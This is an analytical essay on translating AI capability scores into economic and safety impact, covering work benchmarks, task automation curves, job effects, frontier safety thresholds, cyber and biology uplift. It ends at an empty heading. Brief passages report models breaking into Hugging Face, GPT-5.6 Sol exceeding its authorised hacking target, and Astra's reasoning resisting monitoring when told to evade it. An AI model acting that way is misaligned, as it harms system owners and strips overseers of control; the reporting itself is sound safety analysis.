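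The three percentages measure slightly different things. GDPval's 74% includes the 14% of cases that experts called a tie, and an expert can prefer a report without testing whether a client could act on it. A rubric that covers only facts gives no credit for a persuasive memo. But these differences in marking are too small to explain the gap between 74% and 4%, because in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, experts judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

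A single capability index can accommodate all three scores by giving each benchmark its own difficulty, so the spread alone doesn't show that the index is wrong. It shows that the same step on the index would have different effects on the three kinds of work. Mercor's leaderboard now has Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the top of APEX-Agents with 75.5%, compared with 30% in February. That multiplies the odds of success by about seven. If the odds on the other two tests had risen by the same factor, the scores would have changed as follows:

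| | February 2026 | After a sevenfold rise in the odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 74% | 95% | 21 points |
| APEX-Agents | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| Remote Labor Index | 4% | 23% | 19 points |

Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would rise by about the same number of percentage points, but with quite different consequences. Failures on GDPval-style tasks would fall by four fifths, which might persuade some employers to check less of the work. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects an AI could deliver would rise almost sixfold, but clients would still have to reject more than three quarters of its attempts.

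These figures are an illustration, because the same gain in capability raises scores by different amounts on different tests. Mercor has also replaced the original APEX-Agents tasks with version 1.1, so some of the rise from 30% may come from changes to the test.

The latest APEX-Agents scores also do not follow the ECI closely. Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.8%, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the successor to 3.7 Flash, had an ECI of 157 in October, nine points below Fable 5.1. If Gemini 3.7 Flash's ECI was no higher than its successor's, a gap of at least nine ECI points made almost no difference to this kind of professional work.

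A perfect score on any of the three tests wouldn't mean AI could do the whole job. Each task gives the model one set of instructions and accepts one final result, whereas clients usually change their minds, answer questions and comment on drafts. Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to change office work much as coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

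SemiAnalysis objects to choosing tasks by their share of the economy. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models earn back their high price, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on GDPx in early November. A benchmark that covers the whole economy and one that covers only the most profitable fields can therefore give very different impressions of how much useful work models still can't do, even if both are accurate for the work they cover.

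### How much does general ability explain?

Economic benchmarks could disagree with a general index because they measure an ability to do paid work that is distinct from the ability to pass tests, or because models have a mixture of strengths that affects every kind of benchmark. Zhu (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *One Capability or Many?*, using Artificial Analysis's scores from 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model versions with results on all 12 benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting as a separate version. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, represent paid or practical work.

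Zhu first looked for factors, which are underlying abilities inferred from scores that rise and fall together. The standard procedure found only one factor across the 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically. The four work benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with one another. By this test, they measure the same general ability as the other benchmarks.

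A prediction test gave a different result. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either a single general factor or three factors. Three factors predicted the work benchmarks better, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. This improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). However, the single factor predicted them better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

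The three factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks. Models therefore seem to differ in more ways than one number can express, but the differences don't separate skill at tests from skill at paid work. Adding a few economic benchmarks to a general index would not capture these differences, because the index would still combine several strengths into one number.

Even with a correlation of 0.79, models with equal scores can also differ considerably in work quality. If an index and a measure of work quality have a straight-line relationship with correlation r, the spread of work quality among models with the same index score is √(1 − r²) times the spread among all models. At a correlation of 0.79, that is 61% of the full spread. An index that averages many tests should correlate more strongly with work quality than a single benchmark does, but even at a correlation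 of 0.9, the spread would be 44% of the full spread.

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. About half the variation in Zhu's main factor followed release date. With the effect of release date removed, the factor accounted for about 60% of the variation the benchmarks shared, down from 74.5%. A general index is therefore worse for choosing between two models released in the same month, as most buyers must, than for showing that this year's models will be more useful than last year's.

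Tests built around a particular occupation may help with that choice. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, created such tests for 43 of the occupations in GDPval. An AI model played a worker in each occupation and wrote requests the worker might make. Ten models answered the requests, and another AI judged each answer against one from OpenAI's o3-mini.

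The results had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupation. In most comparisons, they predicted those scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. The requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, while Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000, so a company could afford to make a similar test for its own work.

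Ten models is a small sample for comparing correlations, and all ten were well behind the frontier of late 2026. The AI judge may also have been biased. In a related set of tests based on requests from real users, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b won 35 of the 37 work activities that had a clear winner, ahead of models with stronger reputations, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human experts might not have picked the same winners.

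Wan and colleagues also found that the choice of model matters much more for some kinds of work than others. Scores varied most on activities that involve instructing or advising people, and least on checking or keeping records. All three record-keeping activities they tested (maintaining medical records, operational records and equipment inventories) were among the fifth of activities with the least variation. A hospital that uses AI to update patient files might notice little difference between two models that are far apart on the ECI, while a consultancy using them to advise clients might find one clearly better.

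## Does AI take over tasks gradually or in jumps?

Automation can be gradual across many tasks even if AI takes over each task suddenly. Suppose each task becomes worth handing to AI at some critical level of capability. The share of tasks automated at capability C is then the share whose critical level is C or lower, so a ten-point gain automates the tasks whose critical levels lie within those ten points.

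If 100 tasks have critical levels spaced evenly between 100 and 200 on the ECI, every ten-point gain in that range automates ten more tasks. The impact curve is a straight line, even though each task is automated all at once. If instead only 20 of the tasks are evenly spaced and the other 80 have critical levels between 148 and 152, going from 135 to 145 automates two tasks, and going from 145 to 155 automates 82.

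Many tasks can become automatable at once when they depend on the same missing ability. If most of a travel agency's work goes through one booking system, much of that work may become automatable in the month that models learn to use it. These jumps can be hidden in national figures. Travel agents could lose most of their tasks within one year, and bookkeepers could lose most of theirs within a year a decade later, while the share of all tasks that AI does rises steadily.

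### Sixty thousand ratings

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for jumps across most of the US economy. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. A rising tide is slower improvement on all tasks at once.

The researchers, most of them at MIT FutureTech, started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the 63% of the catalogue's 18,786 tasks in which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a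 manager would accept the answer without edits, which counts as task automation.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Models produced an acceptable answer 60% of the time, one as good as an average worker's 50% of the time, and a better one 27% of the time. The chance of an acceptable answer, p, depended surprisingly little on how long the task takes a person:

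ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

Making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a 60% success rate down by about 6.6 percentage points. The fitted curve gives models a 63% chance of success on a one-hour task, 57% on an eight-hour task and 53% on a 40-hour task.

Newer models did better on tasks of every length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%, and the slope of the curve relating success to task length hardly changed. By contrast, larger models' gains over smaller ones were mostly on short tasks.

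The ECI's two reference models, at 130 and 150, were released at the beginning and end of that period. If the best models in the survey improved by about the same 20 points, each point corresponded to half a percentage point of success. If the log-odds of success keep rising at the same rate per point, another 20 points would take success from 70% to 78%, the next 20 to 85%, and the 20 after that to 90%. This impact curve is close to straight in the middle and flattens towards the top. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, which they consider the fast end of what is likely.

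A smooth average doesn't show how abruptly a model's success on any one task changes. A 70% success rate could mean that a model always does seven out of ten tasks well and always fails the other three, or that it does each task well 70% of the time. An employer could hand over seven tasks in the first case and perhaps none in the second. The survey can't distinguish these cases because it collected at most one answer per model for each example.

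### What one doubling of the time horizon buys

METR's results fall much more steeply with task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits this curve to each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Only the ratio of h to t matters, so doubling the horizon has the same effect as halving the length of every task.

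The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons gives the slope. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the log-odds of success are ln 4, or 1.39, higher at the 80% horizon than at the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so each halving of task length adds about 0.6 to the log-odds, compared with 0.08 in the MIT survey.

| Success before the horizon doubles | After, with the MIT slope | After, with METR's slope |
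|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 52% | 64% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% |

Doubling a model's critical length, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, raises its success rate at the original length by about 2 percentage points on the MIT tasks and 14 on METR's. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their own equation to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, shallower than the roughly −2 implied by the horizons. A single curve fitted to weak and strong models together would tend to be flatter than each model's own curve. Even with the shallower slope, a doubling adds 8 points on METR's tasks.

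The time horizon can therefore give a misleading impression of speed. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of office tasks models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, while METR's horizon for software tasks doubled every seven. By this measure, AI is progressing more than twice as fast in office work as in software. Measured by success rate, progress in office work is slower. For a task that models complete half the time, a year adds about 9 percentage points at the rate and slope Mertens and colleagues estimate, and about 24 at METR's. The two measures differ because when the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a slight rise moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. On a curve as flat as the one Mertens and colleagues found, the 80% horizon is over 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon. They prefer to measure progress by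 success rates for this reason.

METR's curve is less abrupt than it looks, at least at the pace METR measured. AI's success rate on tasks of any one length would take nearly three years to rise from 20% to 80%. Tasks also vary in length. The middle 80% of examples in the MIT survey take people between half an hour and 25 hours. That range spans five to six doublings, so METR's 50% horizon would take more than three years to cross it.

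### Why the curves differ

METR's set includes tasks that take people only a few seconds, and models nearly always succeed at those. These tasks explain little of the difference, since the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99 when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks.

The survey's durations are also less reliable than METR's. METR timed people at work on most of its tasks, while the MIT raters estimated how long each task would take, usually after seeing the AI's answers. Bad estimates mix long tasks with short ones, which flattens the curve. However, Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which seems too large an error. Careless rating also flattens the curve, but roughly three quarters of the ratings would have to be random to turn a slope of −1.08 into one of −0.27.

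Mertens and colleagues put more weight on differences in the kind of work. METR's tasks tend to have a definite solution, such as finding a subtle bug, while most of theirs are open-ended. But in their own survey, the slope for computing and mathematical occupations is −0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together. If software work inherently had a steep slope, the slope for these occupations should have been noticeably steeper.

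The format of the test is a more likely cause. GPT-5 put everything a model needed into about 150 words and asked for a single written answer. When a report takes someone a week, they spend much of that time finding figures, waiting for colleagues and rewriting. A model that is given the figures and a 700-word limit may face a problem no harder than one a person could solve in an hour. By contrast, one of METR's eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by a factor of 30 without breaking any of its functions. The model faces all the difficulty a person would, and software marks the result as a success or a failure.

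The length of a task depends on who does it. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A task that an experienced worker estimates at two hours could therefore count as a day-long task in METR's measurements.

Anthropic's Economic Index report, which analyses how people use Claude, found that in ordinary use, too, Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take humans longer. The MIT slope probably understates how quickly success falls with task length for whole projects, and METR's probably overstates it for letters, summaries and plans. In about half of the occupational groups that Mertens and colleagues studied, task length made no detectable difference to success.

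Flat curves can also produce jumps, because tasks of very different lengths reach a given success rate at nearly the same time. Suppose every employer hands over a task once models succeed at it 80% of the time. In mid-2024, by the fitted curve, the best models succeeded at 67% of the survey's six-minute tasks and 44% of its five-day tasks. At the survey's rate of improvement, the shortest tasks would reach 80% only about two and a half years before the longest. METR's horizon would take five or six years to cover the same range of lengths. In practice, employers require different success rates because the costs of checking and of mistakes vary from task to task, and this spreads the handovers out again.

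### From under 1% to 26% in six months

AI research and development has changed much faster than the MIT average. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this work AI performs. By the company's estimate, published in September 2026, Claude led under 1% of it at Anthropic in February and 26% in August.

"Led" refers to a scale from 0 to 5 in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

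The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The best ECI scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, or seven in six months. Claude's share of the lead therefore grew by between three and four percentage points for each ECI point. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, the increase would be just under two percentage points, still several times the half point in the MIT survey.

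Some of that steepness comes from counting only work above a cutoff. In August, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher. If we assume the ratings follow a bell curve, the two August figures put the average at about 3.7. With the same spread, the average in February must have been about 2.8 for 1% of the work to be above level 4. A rise of less than one level could therefore have produced the whole increase from 1% to 26%, and another rise of the same size would take the share to about 85%. Under this assumption, steady progress can look like a sudden takeover when most tasks are just below the cutoff.

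The estimate is weak evidence for the exact size of the change. Anthropic's own model gathered the facts and graded them, and Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". The list of tasks comes from a single month, so it may not represent February's work well. Staff may also have delegated more tasks to AI because they had built better tools and got used to supervising agents, so part of the rise may reflect adoption rather than capability. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one.

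People outside AI companies may also see jumps that people inside don't. If a company releases a model twice a year, its customers see two jumps a year, even if its research advances smoothly. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single leap when Claude Mythos appeared, but that progress looks like a more continuous acceleration once internal models are included.

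AI changed the pace of research less than it changed who led the work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

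AI may also lead many separate tasks without being able to do research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one invention, but it is a reason not to treat the 26% figure as equivalent to a quarter of a researcher.

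### Jobs

Employment is even harder to connect to a capability score. Call centre work would be a good candidate to vanish once AI reached a certain capability level, if any occupation did, because so much of it consists of similar conversations. But even a clear fall in the number of call centre workers wouldn't show how much of the work AI had taken over.

Suppose call centre employment in a rich country fell by 5% over three years, when it would otherwise have grown by 3% a year. Employment would be about 13% lower than it would have been, so the 5% fall would understate the change. But AI might account for only part of that 13%, because companies moving the work to cheaper countries would also reduce employment.

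*AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, published by Outsource Accelerator, a site that promotes outsourcing, puts employment in the Philippines' call centre sector at 2 million in 2025. That is nearly double the 2016 figure and implies growth of 7% or 8% a year, while large US companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. But most of those years came before ChatGPT's launch, so the figure can't show whether growth has slowed since.

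AI can help create call centre jobs abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. Cheaper service may also increase demand. If AI halves the work in each call and the number of calls rises by 50%, a call centre needs 25% fewer staff, but if the number of calls triples, it needs 50% more. Other experts Fortune spoke to think the industry will survive because the technology still isn't good enough. Rising employment is consistent with either explanation, so we can't infer from it how capable the AI is.

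When automation advances slowly, job losses can look more gradual in a large team than in a small one. A call centre with 1,000 agents that automates a tenth of its calls can let 100 people leave without replacing them. A small firm with one receptionist may keep the job unchanged until the remaining work is small enough for a colleague to absorb, then dismiss the receptionist.

To isolate AI's effect on employment, economists often compare occupations that are more and less exposed to it, which requires an accurate measure of exposure. Anthropic's Economic Index weights each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how much it matters to the job. On this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. But the task lists behind such measures can be incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* reports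 that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks missing from the official catalogue, about 13 per occupation. If AI can do 10 of an occupation's 20 listed tasks, its exposure is 50%, but adding 13 missing tasks that AI can't do lowers that to 30%. The same gaps affect the MIT survey, which drew its tasks from that catalogue.

Even with perfect measures of exposure, a fall in employment in exposed occupations relative to others wouldn't show how AI's impact changes as capability rises. New models become available to every occupation at once, and changes in interest rates, recessions or booms over the same period may affect exposed occupations more for reasons unrelated to AI. Employers also act on forecasts, so if a firm stops hiring junior staff in 2026 because it expects better models in 2027, the jobs are lost before capability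 improves.

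## Do equal gains in capability add equal danger?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set critical levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, so their policies don't treat every gain in capability as equally dangerous. A one-point gain on the ECI can bring a model to a new level even if the ten-point gain before it did not. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

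### Why companies set levels

In principle, a company could put a price on each point of capability instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If one ECI point raised the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, it would add $50 million a year in expected damage. But nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened, while it is much easier to find out whether a model can break into a test network.

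A company also has to use its estimate to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back, and it needs a cutoff even if danger rises smoothly. It can therefore set a critical level in its safety policy without claiming that danger jumps there.

In April 2025, OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. If that was right, all the gains in capability up to then had added almost no danger of this kind, even if they had raised productivity.

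The table paraphrases the levels for biology and hacking. Anthropic's levels come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in December. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower level: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Higher level: can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | No level in this policy |
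| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human intervention | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
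| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic covers hacking separately, in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with a California law. OpenAI's levels may soon change. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

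OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For its higher level, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Comparing models against a fixed baseline reveals danger that builds up gradually. If each of five successive models made a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did, the five together would multiply the chance of success by about 2.5, although no single release would look alarming.

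These definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 10,000 novices tried, anywhere from one to 10,000 could succeed, and most of the increase in impact could fall within that range.

Defining a capability level with a number makes it clearer, but also makes it easier to see how arbitrary the level is. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, sets a level for hacking at 50% success on challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A model reaches this level if its time horizon on such challenges grows from seven hours to eight, but not if it grows from one hour to seven. There is no reason to think that the smaller step adds more danger than the larger one.

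All of these are wholly or mostly capability thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish them from risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. For example, a company might set a limit, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend using them to help set capability thresholds and then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's levels fall in between, because they describe what a model can do in terms of the expected harm it adds.

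Risk can change while capability stays the same. If a company offers a model to 50 vetted organisations instead of 50 million people, the model is just as capable, but far fewer attackers can use it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward both in finding software flaws and in working out how to exploit them. An attacker needs both skills, because after noticing that a program mishandles its memory, they must still construct an input that uses the mistake to take control of the computer.

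Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, reviewed the public evidence for each skill separately. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. (At the frontier's recent pace, seven months of progress on the general ECI is about eight points.)

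Some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because some early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks. Newer, harder benchmarks did show a difference.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles but a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The released version of Mythos Preview completed the entire attack on one simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Every other model had failed all ten of its attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but a first success after repeated failures is the pattern a threshold effect would produce.

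Breaking into a test network doesn't show whether a model has reached a capability level such as OpenAI's, which refers to well-defended targets. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI's researchers couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

Epoch thought it was unclear how large the practical advance in finding flaws was. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Part of this increase may have come from searching much harder, because Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

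The best counter-example is curl, widely used and heavily checked software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

A large gain in only one of the two skills can still add a lot of danger. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in 80% of targets but can exploit only 10% of those flaws, so it breaks into 8% of targets. Finding a flaw in every target would raise that share to 10%, while exploiting 50% of the flaws it already finds would raise it to 40%. Mythos Preview made its clearest advance in exploitation, which was the bottleneck if earlier models were already good at finding flaws, as Epoch believes.

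### A small step on the general index

Progress in hacking can look very different from progress in general ability. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz judged that Mythos fit the overall trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, though he considered the renewed ability to build larger models itself a break. But he thought Mythos had crossed a threshold in cybersecurity and become "quite scary".

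OpenAI's next model shows the contrast in numbers. GPT-6 Astra was about four ECI points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the estimates given earlier, or three to four months of progress at the usual pace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports both models' results on hacking tests, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards it applies to the public version:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds of success multiplied by |
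|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 |

Astra gained only 0.3 points on Artificial Analysis's general index, from 60.9 to 61.2, while the odds of exploiting a recent flaw rose elevenfold. OpenAI built the test of recent flaws because models might have seen older ones in training. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on the original ExploitBench, which uses older flaws.

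The hacking tests also give different sizes for the step, partly because of how they were built. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of attack it asks for. If the true figure is 65%, Astra solved about 65% of the solvable tasks and Sol 47%. Astra's odds of success are then slightly more than twice Sol's, up from 1.7 times without the adjustment but still far below the factor of eleven.

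On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it had paused some training, including work on Astra, after its models broke into Hugging Face, and had strengthened isolation and monitoring during the pause. It then released a version that reviews code for flaws and helps fix them but refuses to write exploits. OpenAI's case for releasing a model with Critical capability depended on keeping that capability from attackers.

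The danger of a model attacking something on its own initiative depends on its behaviour as well as its skill. When OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible hacking tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. Models can behave differently outside a test, though, and OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when both were asked to evade monitoring. Still, a more capable model can be less dangerous in one way, and a capability index can't show this.

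### When defenders have the same models

The skills that help an attacker break into a program also help its owner to repair it. Whether a better model adds danger therefore depends on who gains more from it. Suppose attackers and a software company learn of a flaw on the same day, and the company's customers need 30 days to install a repair. Attackers can do damage only if they can exploit the flaw sooner than that:

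| Days attackers need to build an exploit | Days of exposure if repairs take 30 days | Days of exposure if repairs take 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |

Each row makes attackers twice as fast. If repairs take 30 days, the first doubling adds no exposure, the next two add ten days each, and the last adds five. The curve is flat, then steep, then flattens again as exposure approaches 30 days. If AI also helps the company halve its repair time, attackers need to be twice as fast as they otherwise would to cause any exposure.

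Epoch expects something like the steep stretch if models like Mythos become widely available. Companies would then have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Better models can help with this even where they don't find more flaws. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both noted that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, probably because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. If each report takes an hour to check, finding a real flaw takes an average of ten hours when one report in ten is real, but only two when half are.

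One way to use this is to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but vetted professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions.

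Restricting access to a model slows attackers down, but it may also delay repairs at the many organisations that need to fix their software and won't have special access. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would stop some legitimate work on fixing flaws. A restriction will probably reduce danger while attackers have no comparable model, but it could increase danger once they do.

### Novices in the laboratory

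In biology, the worrying scores come from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. If danger rose in proportion to such scores, a novice with o3 would already have been more dangerous than most virologists.

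In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site tested whether this kind of knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, it randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with only the internet. They attempted five tasks that together represented part of the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group.

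| | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points (−9 to +6) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points (−2 to +29) |

The intervals are simple approximations from the group sizes. Four people completed the workflow with AI and five without it, so the main result shows no benefit. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap, in growing cells, just missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

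The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a worrying one. For the whole workflow, the upper end of the interval is a completion rate of nearly 13%, about double the internet group's 6.6%. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. An increase of that size would matter a great deal to someone worried about a rare disaster, even if most novices still failed.

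In another trial that year, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered difficult biology questions on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, much as they had on Merali's business tasks.

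AI multiplied success by about four on written biology tasks and by about 1.4 on laboratory tasks. The exact ratio between these gains means little, because the two trials used different people, models and tasks, and their intervals nearly overlap at their ends. But a smaller gain in the laboratory is what we would expect if practical skill is the bottleneck. A person can have the right instructions and still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. If so, a further ten points on a written test may add little danger from novices, unless the model also gets better at coaching someone through physical work.

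The gain could matter more to an expert. Someone who already has the practical skill may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring field, which a model could supply. This is one reason to set separate levels, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, for helping novices with known weapons and helping skilled teams with new ones. The laboratory trial tested only novices, so it did not measure how much a model could help skilled teams make new weapons.

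The study also gives little evidence about how the benefit changes as models improve, because it only compared using mid-2025 models with using no AI. Repeating the same tasks with stronger models would show whether the benefit stays near 1.4 or rises sharply at some point. Until someone does that, a company with a much more capable model has to decide whether to rely on a reassuring laboratory result from older models or a less reassuring written test score from its new one.

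### Turning a score into a risk estimate

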